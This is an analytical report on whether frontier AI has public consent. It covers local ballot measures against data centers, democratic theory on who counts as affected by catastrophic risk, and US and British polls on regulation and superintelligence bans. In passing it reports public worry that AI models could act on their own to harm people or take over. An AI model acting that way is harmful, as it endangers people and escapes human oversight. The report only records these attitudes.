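Harwood, a town of about 940 people, already had a data center under construction when it voted. Its mayor and the mayor of nearby Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives in Harwood, said residents learned of the project about three weeks before work began that September. An Applied Digital executive replied that the company holds town halls and other meetings beyond what the law requires.

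Swartz and other residents drafted a measure that would have required independent reviews, public hearings and written findings for large developments. Voters rejected it 325 to 105. The measure would not have affected the existing project, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that it would have put a heavy financial burden on a small city and could have applied to other businesses.

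A resident who disliked the data center could therefore have voted no to avoid the cost of the reviews. The result shows that most voters did not want the new rules, but it is poor evidence that they accepted the data center. Work on the site had started more than a year before the vote.

### What companies offer

Developers usually promise jobs and tax revenue. Some sign community benefit agreements, which are contracts that commit them to measures such as local hiring, environmental protection or paying for infrastructure. *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) recommends these agreements because a community can enforce them, but warns that they depend on how much bargaining power the community has. Rogelberg reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have started to advertise benefits for host communities alongside their building plans.

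The promise of jobs is often weak because a data center needs few workers once it is built. Route Fifty's *This data center is getting a $77 million tax break* describes a project that would create one job. Tax breaks also weaken the promise of revenue. An adviser quoted in *Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists' guide for local governments, warns that towns that give too much away lose the main reason to want a data center.

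*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers may cost the state $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters connected such breaks with the closing of their schools, which gave those voters a financial reason to oppose the data centers.

It is hard to tell whether companies' offers change votes. All 13 of the November measures that favored data centers failed, so whatever they offered there was not enough. A better test would compare similar towns with and without a firm offer. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 04/10/2026* (2026) describes county supervisors who approved a project despite organized resistance, and calls it one of the few cases in which supporters had mobilized successfully.

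Several measures set conditions for data centers without forbidding them. Perry, Ohio, voted to require financial guarantees from developers of the largest data centers who want certain tax incentives. Grove City, also in Ohio, will require a public vote on any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day, as Bonatesta reports. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a public vote on tax increment financing districts above $10 million, as Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports. In such a district, a town pays for roads or pipes with the extra property tax it expects a development to bring in.

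Voters in these places resemble the Latin American communities that Joyce and Thomson described, which wanted a share of the benefits and some control over the project. A company might win them over with better terms, but it would have a much harder time in Monterey Park, California, where voters approved a permanent ban on data centers by 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

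### Were voters rejecting AI?

People mostly give local reasons for opposing data centers. Residents at public meetings complain of noise, pollution, heavy use of water and power, and secret deals, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). Jamil Davis, who organized voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) also names the amount of land data centers take up as a concern. The Monterey Park ban was presented to voters as a way to protect air, drinking water and public health, and avoid higher electricity and water rates.

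Neighbors would have most of the same complaints about a warehouse that used as much water and power and ran noisy generators all night, because none of these complaints is about what AI models do. A nurse who uses a chatbot every day can vote against a data center because her electricity bill has gone up, while someone who is terrified of AI might vote for one because the town needs the taxes.

Other evidence suggests that AI itself mattered to some voters. In the NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result cannot show which one they had in mind. Representative Greg Casar, who wants stricter AI laws, called the revolt an "early tremor" of a bigger political fight over AI, but the ballots did not test that prediction.

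IHRB argues that opposition to data centers and unease about frontier AI both result from a failure to give the people affected much influence over the decision. This seems right about procedure. Harwood's residents objected to learning of the project so late, and people who have never lived near a data center could make a similar complaint about how companies release new models. But the two groups may still oppose different things, even if both object to being left out.

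The votes therefore show that many communities have refused to host data centers, but not that they object to the AI models trained there. Researchers could estimate how much AI adds to the opposition by comparing support for the same building between two groups of residents, one told that it will train AI models and the other that it will store hospital records. Both groups would be told to expect the same water use, noise and effect on bills.

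### Does the building just move elsewhere?

A mining company cannot move an ore deposit, so a community that refuses a mine can keep the ore in the ground. A company can more easily build a data center somewhere else. Franks and colleagues warn that even in mining, a company that withdraws early may simply move the damage elsewhere. When the Indian villages refused the bauxite mine, the refinery it would have supplied had to get its ore from another source.

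Suppose a company needs one data center and would accept any of five towns, each of which has a 70% chance of refusing. If the towns decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The company therefore has an 83% chance of finding a site, even though each town will probably refuse. With ten towns, its chance is 97%.

Data center bans in well-organized towns could also push more projects into towns with no lawyers and no money for a campaign. Mahoney reports that data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color, and that much of the current movement against them grew out of a fight in Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site run by Elon Musk's company xAI.

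A statewide moratorium is harder to avoid, because one decision closes hundreds of possible sites at once. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Stanciuc's list of Texas sites under construction includes a 6,400-megawatt data center meant mostly for Anthropic, so restrictions there could directly affect a frontier AI company. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) tells developers that community opposition and new laws and policies now affect whether and when projects go ahead, as well as where.

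Widespread refusal of data centers could slow frontier AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. A single town that refuses one avoids the noise and water use, but the company can train the same model in another state or country. The town would still be exposed to any catastrophic risk from that model.

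## Whose acceptance counts when the risk falls on everyone?

A mine's social license comes from the people around it, who are usually fairly easy to identify because they live in the same valley, drink from the same river or graze animals beside the road. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI could kill people on every continent, so a company that wanted the acceptance of everyone at risk would have to ask roughly 8.3 billion people. Some would probably suffer more than others (an engineered virus, for example, would kill more people where hospitals are poor), but nobody can say in advance which places would be safe.

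### Who counts as affected?

Stuart and colleagues note that even in mining, scholars disagree about who counts as a stakeholder, how to weigh groups that want different things, and how much agreement a license requires. In practice, companies tend to look for people who live nearby, people the project could harm, and people with the power to disrupt it. For frontier AI these are mostly different people, whereas at a mine they are often the same, since villagers living downstream may also be close enough to block the road.

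If nearness decides who counts, an AI company needs the acceptance of people who live beside its data centers. These people put up with the noise, but they are no more likely to die in an AI catastrophe than people in Kenya. Stuart and colleagues say that some companies treat the issues as purely local because this makes a license easier to claim. An AI company could likewise claim a license after winning over one Texas county.

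If acceptance counts only when it comes from people who can disrupt the work, an AI company needs the acceptance of its engineers, its investors and the staff of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Many of these people profit from AI. A farmer in Malawi cannot slow the work down, so her acceptance would not count, even though she could die if the technology causes a catastrophe.

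Exposure to harm is the most defensible test of whose acceptance counts, but everyone meets it. IHRB takes roughly this view. It wants companies to talk about "rights-holders" instead of stakeholders, and it counts users, workers, the neighbors of data centers and populations exposed to wider risks among them. It calls for shared safety standards and independent audits, but does not explain how billions of rights-holders could accept or refuse the risk.

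### The all-affected principle

Democratic theorists face a similar problem when they ask who should be allowed to vote. A group cannot settle this by voting, because someone must first decide who votes on it. One answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that the principle is appealing because people with no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they cannot control.

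*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) argued that the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it includes far more people than most of its supporters had assumed. Suppose Americans vote on whether companies may build superintelligence, and only people whom the decision actually affects are entitled to vote. Brazilians would face a new risk, and so be entitled to vote, only if the answer was yes. Nobody could know whether they were entitled to vote until after the count, and letting them vote might have changed the result.

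Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone a decision might possibly affect, which gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. In a later paper, *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin still held that an ideal democracy would put no limit on who may vote, only on what they may vote on. Since a worldwide electorate is impractical, one fallback is to make countries compensate the outsiders they harm. That could work for polluted rivers but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid.

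Critics object that a principle that includes everyone cannot draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. They also say that being affected is too weak a reason for a vote. A new bakery takes customers from the one across the street, but that doesn't give the old bakery's owner a right to vote on whether the new one opens. The second objection is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because being killed would meet any sensible threshold for a serious effect.

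It is also unclear whether everyone affected should have an equal vote. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects them. For AI, that might give a five-year-old, who has perhaps seventy years to lose, much more weight than an 85-year-old. Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. People who cared only about AI could then use all their voting power on it, and might outvote a larger group who had saved some for decisions about schools and wages.

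The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which only people who are subject to an authority must have a say in its decisions. Americans get to vote for the people who write American AI laws because they have to obey those laws, while Brazilians, who don't have to obey them, get no vote. The best argument for this view is that courts and police force people to comply with laws, which calls for a justification that a bakery doesn't need when it takes a competitor's customers. The principle also fits the way countries already run elections.

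The all-subjected principle has more trouble with harm that crosses borders. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific until 1974. Australians and New Zealanders were not subject to French law, but their governments objected to the fallout and took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The court never decided whether the tests were lawful, because France announced that it would stop them. A defender of the principle can reply that France had a duty not to harm its neighbors, and could meet that duty without letting them vote in French elections. This seems right, but it also means that French voters' approval could not have made the fallout acceptable. On either principle, Americans cannot accept a catastrophic risk on behalf of Brazilians.

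### Children and people not yet born

About 2.4 billion people are under 18. Parents can consent to a risky operation for a child because they expect the child to benefit. It is much less clear that they can consent to a risk of the child's death when much of the gain goes to a company's shareholders.

Nobody can ask people who have not been born whether they accept a risk. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a decision made now could affect about 1.3 billion people born in the next decade, and many more after that. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* argues that future people are no reason to abandon the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect any of them except our close descendants.

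This sounds absurd, but a well-known argument, which philosophers call the non-identity problem, supports something like it. A major policy changes which couples meet and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. Suppose a woman is born in 2200 into a world that AI systems govern badly. She cannot say that another policy would have made her better off, since under that policy she would never have been born. If humanity dies out before 2200, she will never be born, so she cannot object to that either.

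The argument may show that no particular person in 2200 has a complaint, but not that the bad future is acceptable. Many philosophers think it can be wrong to cause such a future even if no particular person is worse off. The argument also does not apply to children who are already alive. People who do not exist yet cannot accept or refuse anything, so at best someone else can speak for them. Wales, for example, has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies but cannot veto their decisions.

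### How many people would have agreed?

If all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States agreed to the risk, they would make up about 4% of the 8.3 billion people exposed to it.

If 65% of the world's population agreed, the remaining 35% would be about 2.9 billion people, roughly the combined population of India and China.

These figures include children among the people who can agree. The world has about 5.9 billion adults. If all of them voted and 65% said yes, that landslide would represent 3.8 billion people, or 46% of everyone alive, which is less than half of the people at risk.

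### How attitudes differ between countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries. A median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

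Ipsos' *The British reserve*, which draws on a 32-country survey, reports that 62% of people in Britain say products and services using AI make them nervous and 29% say they are excited by them. People in China are much more positive. In a 47-country KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, 69% of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

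Surveys from 2026 show a similar split between richer and poorer countries. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, excluding China, whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that also found concern was especially widespread in high-income ones.

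Gallup's results, also from 37 countries, look more positive. In 34 of those countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Someone can feel good about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs, so these results do not contradict Pew's.

National averages also hide a lot of disagreement. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used 2024 data from 29 countries on attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI taking people's jobs. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

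None of these questions was about whether people would accept a chance of catastrophe. Public First came closest, since many of its respondents worried about losing control of advanced AI, and some described it taking over. A Nigerian student who expects AI to help her find work has not agreed to a risk of extinction. Asterisk magazine also warns that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in China, where many people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Some of them may be keen to use AI because they fear being left behind.

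### Can one country's enthusiasm license a risk to another?

A passenger who agrees to ride with a drunk driver does not consent on behalf of pedestrians. Similarly, Indians who are happy with AI can accept a risk to themselves, but their acceptance does not give a company permission to endanger the British.

The best reply is that refusing AI can also hurt people in other countries. If advanced AI would cure malaria, a veto by worried Britons could lead to deaths in Nigeria, and the Nigerians never agreed to that either. This is a serious argument against letting the most worried country decide for everyone. But people can end a delay if it proves too harmful, although that would not help those who had already died, while nobody can reverse extinction. The malaria example is also a clearer argument for building medical AI than for building superintelligence.

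An American company that cited Indian enthusiasm as its social license would also have to explain why British nervousness did not count. The US government oversees most of the leading companies, but much of the world does not trust it to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 37% of people did, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI. Trust varies by region. In the 2026 survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the United States, as The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports.

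### Does everyone have to agree?

Requiring unanimity protects each person from being sacrificed for the benefit of others. Doctors testing a new drug need every volunteer's consent, and cannot enroll someone just because most other patients agreed. If everyone understood and accepted a risk, hardly anyone would have grounds to complain.

Requiring unanimous consent would forbid almost everything. If each of 8.3 billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,300 would refuse, and any one of them could stop the project. The same rule would ban air travel, since planes sometimes crash into people who never agreed to flights overhead. It would also let one person hold out for a bribe.

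A society can give objectors some power without letting each of them stop everything. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies this mathematically, building on work by the economist Hervé Moulin. He showed that a group can have the power to rule out a share of the options equal to its share of the voters, but no more, if at least one option must always remain. With ten voters and eleven options, for example, each voter can strike out one option and at least one will remain, but if each could strike out two, they could eliminate all eleven.

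Suppose the world is choosing among 20 AI policies, numbered from safest (1) to riskiest (20). A cautious 35% of people prefer lower numbers and the other 65% prefer higher ones. Under the version of the rule that Dong and colleagues propose, a group can block an option only if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer more than a certain share of the options to it. For the cautious group that share is 65%, or 13 policies, so it can block any of policies 15 to 20 that its members find unacceptable. On the same condition, the majority can block policies 1 to 12. If both groups block all they can, policies 13 and 14 remain. This outcome is closer to what the majority wants but excludes the policies the minority fears most.

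This protects a minority better than giving every person a veto. However, Dong and colleagues start with a fixed set of voters, so their method does not determine whether Brazilians belong in it. The result also depends on who writes the list of policies. A company could add several reckless ones so that the minority uses up its blocking power on them.

### Would a majority be enough?

Approval by a majority of everyone affected is a more practical standard than unanimity, because no single person can block a project. It also counts a Malawian farmer the same as a Californian investor. Majority approval is easier to defend for a risk of extinction than for a mine, because people who vote to accept that risk also expose themselves to it, while townspeople who outvote herders can confine the mine's damage to the herders' land.

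A majority who accept the risk may still gain much more than the people they outvote. Someone who owns AI shares, or who is dying of a disease that AI might cure, has a reason to gamble that a healthy 20-year-old does not. A simple majority could also impose the risk on more than four billion people. Requiring two-thirds or 90% would reduce that number, but the choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. Dong and colleagues say that it depends on the application, and that even 40% may be enough for some decisions. Nobody has ever held a worldwide vote, and in many countries people could not vote freely. For now, a global majority is more useful as a standard for judging a company's claim to public support than as a procedure.

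### What if each country decides for itself?

Letting each country decide for itself avoids the need for a world vote. Countries already have governments, courts and, in many cases, elections, and they can reach different answers about data centers or chatbots in schools. Their needs also differ, so a country with few doctors may reasonably accept more mistakes from a medical AI than one with many.

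A country's acceptance is enough for harms that stay inside its borders, but a catastrophic risk also falls on countries that haven't accepted it. If each country can license only its own companies, one that says yes exposes everyone, including people in all the countries that said no. If every country has to say yes, any one of them, even one as small as Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, can block a project that the rest of the world wants. If 195 countries decided independently and each had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.95¹⁹⁵, or about 1 in 22,000.

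Governments could instead negotiate common limits, with a rule for what happens if some refuse. They would be speaking for citizens who disagree with one another, and some governments have never won a free election. This still seems the most workable of these approaches, as long as the countries that build frontier AI cannot overrule all the others. Favorable opinion in each country would not be enough, because governments would also have to agree on how much risk to allow and who could stop a company that exceeded it.

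## What do American and British polls say about slowing and regulating AI?

Most Americans and Britons say AI is developing too fast and want their governments to regulate it more strictly. This section covers worry, pace, regulation and a ban on superintelligence separately, because grouping them together as opposition to AI would hide differences in people's views. For example, a nurse might worry about AI, think it is developing at a sensible pace because her hospital needs it, want strict safety laws, and have no view on whether to ban superintelligence.

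### How worried are Americans?

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan institute funded mostly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, has asked Americans about AI since 2021. In June 2026 it asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares the answers with those from earlier years.

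| Year | More excited | Both equally | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The change after that is too small to mean much, since the latest poll has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and later changed the wording (Pew Research Center, 2026). The new wording can't explain the rise, because the answers in December 2022 were almost the same as those given to the old wording a year earlier.

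The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

Gallup, which polls on AI with Bentley University, also found that young adults' views of AI had worsened. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 say AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Among all adults, the figure rose from 31% to 39%, close to its 2023 level of 40%.

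How positive people sound about AI depends heavily on the words a poll offers them. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 40% of Americans were more anxious than hopeful, 27% were more hopeful and 26% were equally both. The share who were mostly hopeful was three times the share who were mostly excited in Pew's survey. Someone can hope that AI will help to cure cancer without being excited to see more of it in daily life.

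Pollsters also get different answers when people can choose several feelings. When YouGov (2026), a commercial polling company, let 1,099 adult citizens choose as many as they liked, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned". Some of the people Pew counts as concerned may really be cautious, a milder attitude.

People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In a separate survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% a positive one. 31% expected a negative effect on them personally, and 23% a positive one.

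### Do Americans think AI is moving too fast?

In late September 2026, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% called it too fast and 8% too slow. Another 27% said it was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% to 54%), and people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60.

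Other polls in 2026 gave broadly similar results. In a Fox News poll, about 60% of voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). In a May YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 71% of respondents thought so (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*).

Pew asked a similar question in its February survey but let people say they were not sure.

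| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Almost none reported |

The share saying "too fast" was nearly the same in both polls. The "not sure" answers in Pew's poll seem to have come from people who would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slow". If so, a poll without that option makes the public look more content with the pace than it is. The comparison is rough, because the polls were seven months apart and used different wording. A pollster could test the effect properly by offering "not sure" to a random half of one sample.

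In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but someone delighted with AI could say the same. Saying that AI is moving too fast is a criticism, though it still leaves open what anyone should do about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported the broadcaster's own poll, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

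The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that organized the October 2025 open letter against superintelligence, surveyed Americans that month and got a seemingly different result. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe.

The CBS and Future of Life Institute results conflict less than they seem to. A pause "until safety is proven" is temporary in principle, so someone who expects it to last six months may support it while opposing a permanent stop. A supporter who thinks advanced AI can never be proven safe would be backing something close to a ban. The question doesn't distinguish between these supporters, so it's weak evidence that most Americans want to stop AI development.

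### Who do Americans want to regulate AI?

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 how much the government had done to regulate AI. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said too little, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Navigator got a similar result in October when it asked about future regulation: 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less.

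Worry about AI explains only part of this. In an earlier Annenberg survey, from spring 2026, 43% of the people who expected AI to have a very positive effect still said the government had done too little, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation.

The gap between the parties depends on how the question is worded. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. In Navigator's poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, a gap of 13 points. One likely reason is that Democrats treat a question about what the government has done as a chance to criticize President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. Still, most people in both parties want stricter rules, which is unusual in American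 politics.

Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so effectively. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% trusted the Republicans.

People seem much more certain that they want AI regulated than about who should regulate it. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to do so, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, and a third chose a new federal agency. AI companies and an international organization got 21% each. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to. Another 33% weren't sure, while only 1% were unsure whether there was too little regulation.

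### What do British polls show?

On 24 December 2024, two trade publications emphasized different findings from the same British government survey. UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* (2024) reported that 43% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 33% a negative one. Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, led with the survey's conclusion that public perceptions were "dominated by concerns". Both reports were accurate, and the findings are compatible because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still talk mostly about the harm.

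The survey was *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a yearly tracker for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which both promotes AI and oversees policy on it. DSIT has since published a much larger survey of 30,698 adults, carried out between November 2025 and March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Respondents rated AI's effect on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Most (58%) chose a number from 4 to 7, while 8% chose 1 and 2% chose 10. Because this was the survey's first year, it can't show whether the British public is becoming more or less positive about AI.

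In the same survey, four in five adults agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, 78% to make their development more transparent, and 71% to stop AI from replacing jobs. Each question mentioned a benefit of legislation but no drawback, which makes it easy to agree.

A poll question that mentions a downside of regulation can produce a majority for caution about new laws. In *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, 56% of respondents said policymakers should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Some people would probably agree with both ITIF and DSIT, since a government can move carefully and still pass a law.

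Research institutes that favor stronger regulation have also found support for it. In *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the National Centre for Social Research describes a survey of British adults that it conducted in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The survey had 3,513 respondents and was part of a program with public research funding. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

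In a later Ada Lovelace Institute poll, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with powers to enforce its decisions, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Parker, who works at the institute, argues in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that the government has chosen lighter regulation than it once planned and than the public wants.

The *UK AI Compass* reports a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults for Diffusion, an organization working with a charity, the Minderoo Foundation. In the survey, 65% thought AI was moving too fast, close to the American figures, and 80% did not trust the government to manage it. It also found that 78% wanted the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, or something like it to have real powers to make AI safe. Diffusion also tested political messages as part of the project, so it had an interest in finding demands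 politicians could campaign on. Even so, it concluded that Britons did not want to switch AI off.

Support for controls crosses party lines in Britain too, though less evenly. In the same survey, 90% of Green voters wanted to rein in the power of the US billionaires behind AI, compared with 73% of Labour voters, 55% of Reform voters and 47% of Conservatives. The word "billionaires" may have widened the gap between parties. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) also found in the British Social Attitudes survey that people's political outlook shapes how they see AI.

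The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to adopt AI quickly and has received large donations from Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison. It paid Ipsos to question 3,727 adults in mid-2025, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. But 38% saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) similarly reports that seven in ten people in a university survey a year later were worried about AI's economic impact.

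### What happens when a question mentions China?

In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

In 2024, the research firm Public First asked British adults to choose between putting responsible development first, even if this meant that countries like China took the lead, and trying to stay at the technological frontier. Respondents narrowly favored responsible development, by 43% to 39%.

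The Fox question let respondents choose caution and assume that America would stay ahead of China anyway, while the British question required respondents to accept that China might overtake them. The polls also differ in country and date, so the wording can't account for the whole difference in results. But the comparison suggests that support for caution is much weaker when it has a stated downside.

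(ITIF's report appears to describe the same British poll, because it gives the same two percentages. It describes the choice as one between responsibility and speed, without mentioning China, so its readers could not tell how hard the question had been.)

Americans don't seem to give competition with China a high priority relative to other aims. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same about competing with China. However, people could call every aim important. A better poll would ask Americans whether they would accept slower development if it meant China built the most capable AI first.

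### Would people ban superintelligence?

Most of the polls described so far asked about AI in general. Respondents might have been thinking of chatbots, faked videos or job applications, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect.

The British campaign group ControlAI, which wants such a ban, had YouGov question 2,344 adults in January 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), support varied a good deal with the proposal:

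| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Stopping the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| A licensing regime | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that can repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibiting AI that can become smarter than humans | 60% |

The second and last rows come from the same survey, which makes the 13-point gap between them informative. Superintelligence is by definition smarter than humans, so the two proposals cover much of the same technology. But the proposal in the last row is a ban, while people who only want the technology to arrive more slowly can support the one in the second row. The word "superintelligence" may also sound more alarming than "smarter than humans".

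Even the least popular proposal had 60% support, so support for a ban isn't limited to a fringe. The main reason to doubt the results is that many respondents had probably never thought about the question before YouGov asked it. ControlAI chose the questions and had an obvious interest in the result, as the Future of Life Institute did in America. YouGov's involvement makes a sound sample more likely, but it doesn't make the questions neutral. A pollster with no stake in the answer could give people the best arguments on both sides, including the medical benefits they might lose, and see whether a majority still supported the proposals.

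### Do people trust AI companies?

Pew's February survey asked how much confidence Americans had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% answered "not too much" or "none". That last figure was also 59% in August 2024, so distrust of the companies had not grown in those 18 months.

Gallup asks Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly, a question that covers banks and supermarkets as well as AI developers. In 2026, 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

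Neither question names a company, so the results describe the reputation of the industry as a whole. They don't show whether people trust Google more than OpenAI, or whether any company has earned more trust by behaving much better than its rivals.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

When Navigator asks Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, few choose AI, but the number is rising quickly.

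| Date | Chose AI among their top five |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

By October AI was level with crime and taxes, but still well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). The 21% also includes people who would have put AI fifth. In another survey at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that only 19% of Americans expected AI to affect their own lives a great deal, while 38% expected it to have little or no effect.

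These numbers look very different from the NBC exit poll in November, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. One reason is that the exit pollsters asked voters about the issue directly. It is easy to call an issue important when a pollster brings it up, whereas choosing five from a list means leaving others out. The list is a better guide to what people would give up for stricter AI laws.

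There is less evidence from Britain. The *UK AI Compass* reports that the voters who have left Labour since 2024 are the most worried about AI, but it acknowledges that AI doesn't fully explain why they left. Someone who is struggling to pay the rent might leave Labour and distrust AI companies for the same reason, without caring much about AI policy.

### Have people withdrawn their acceptance?

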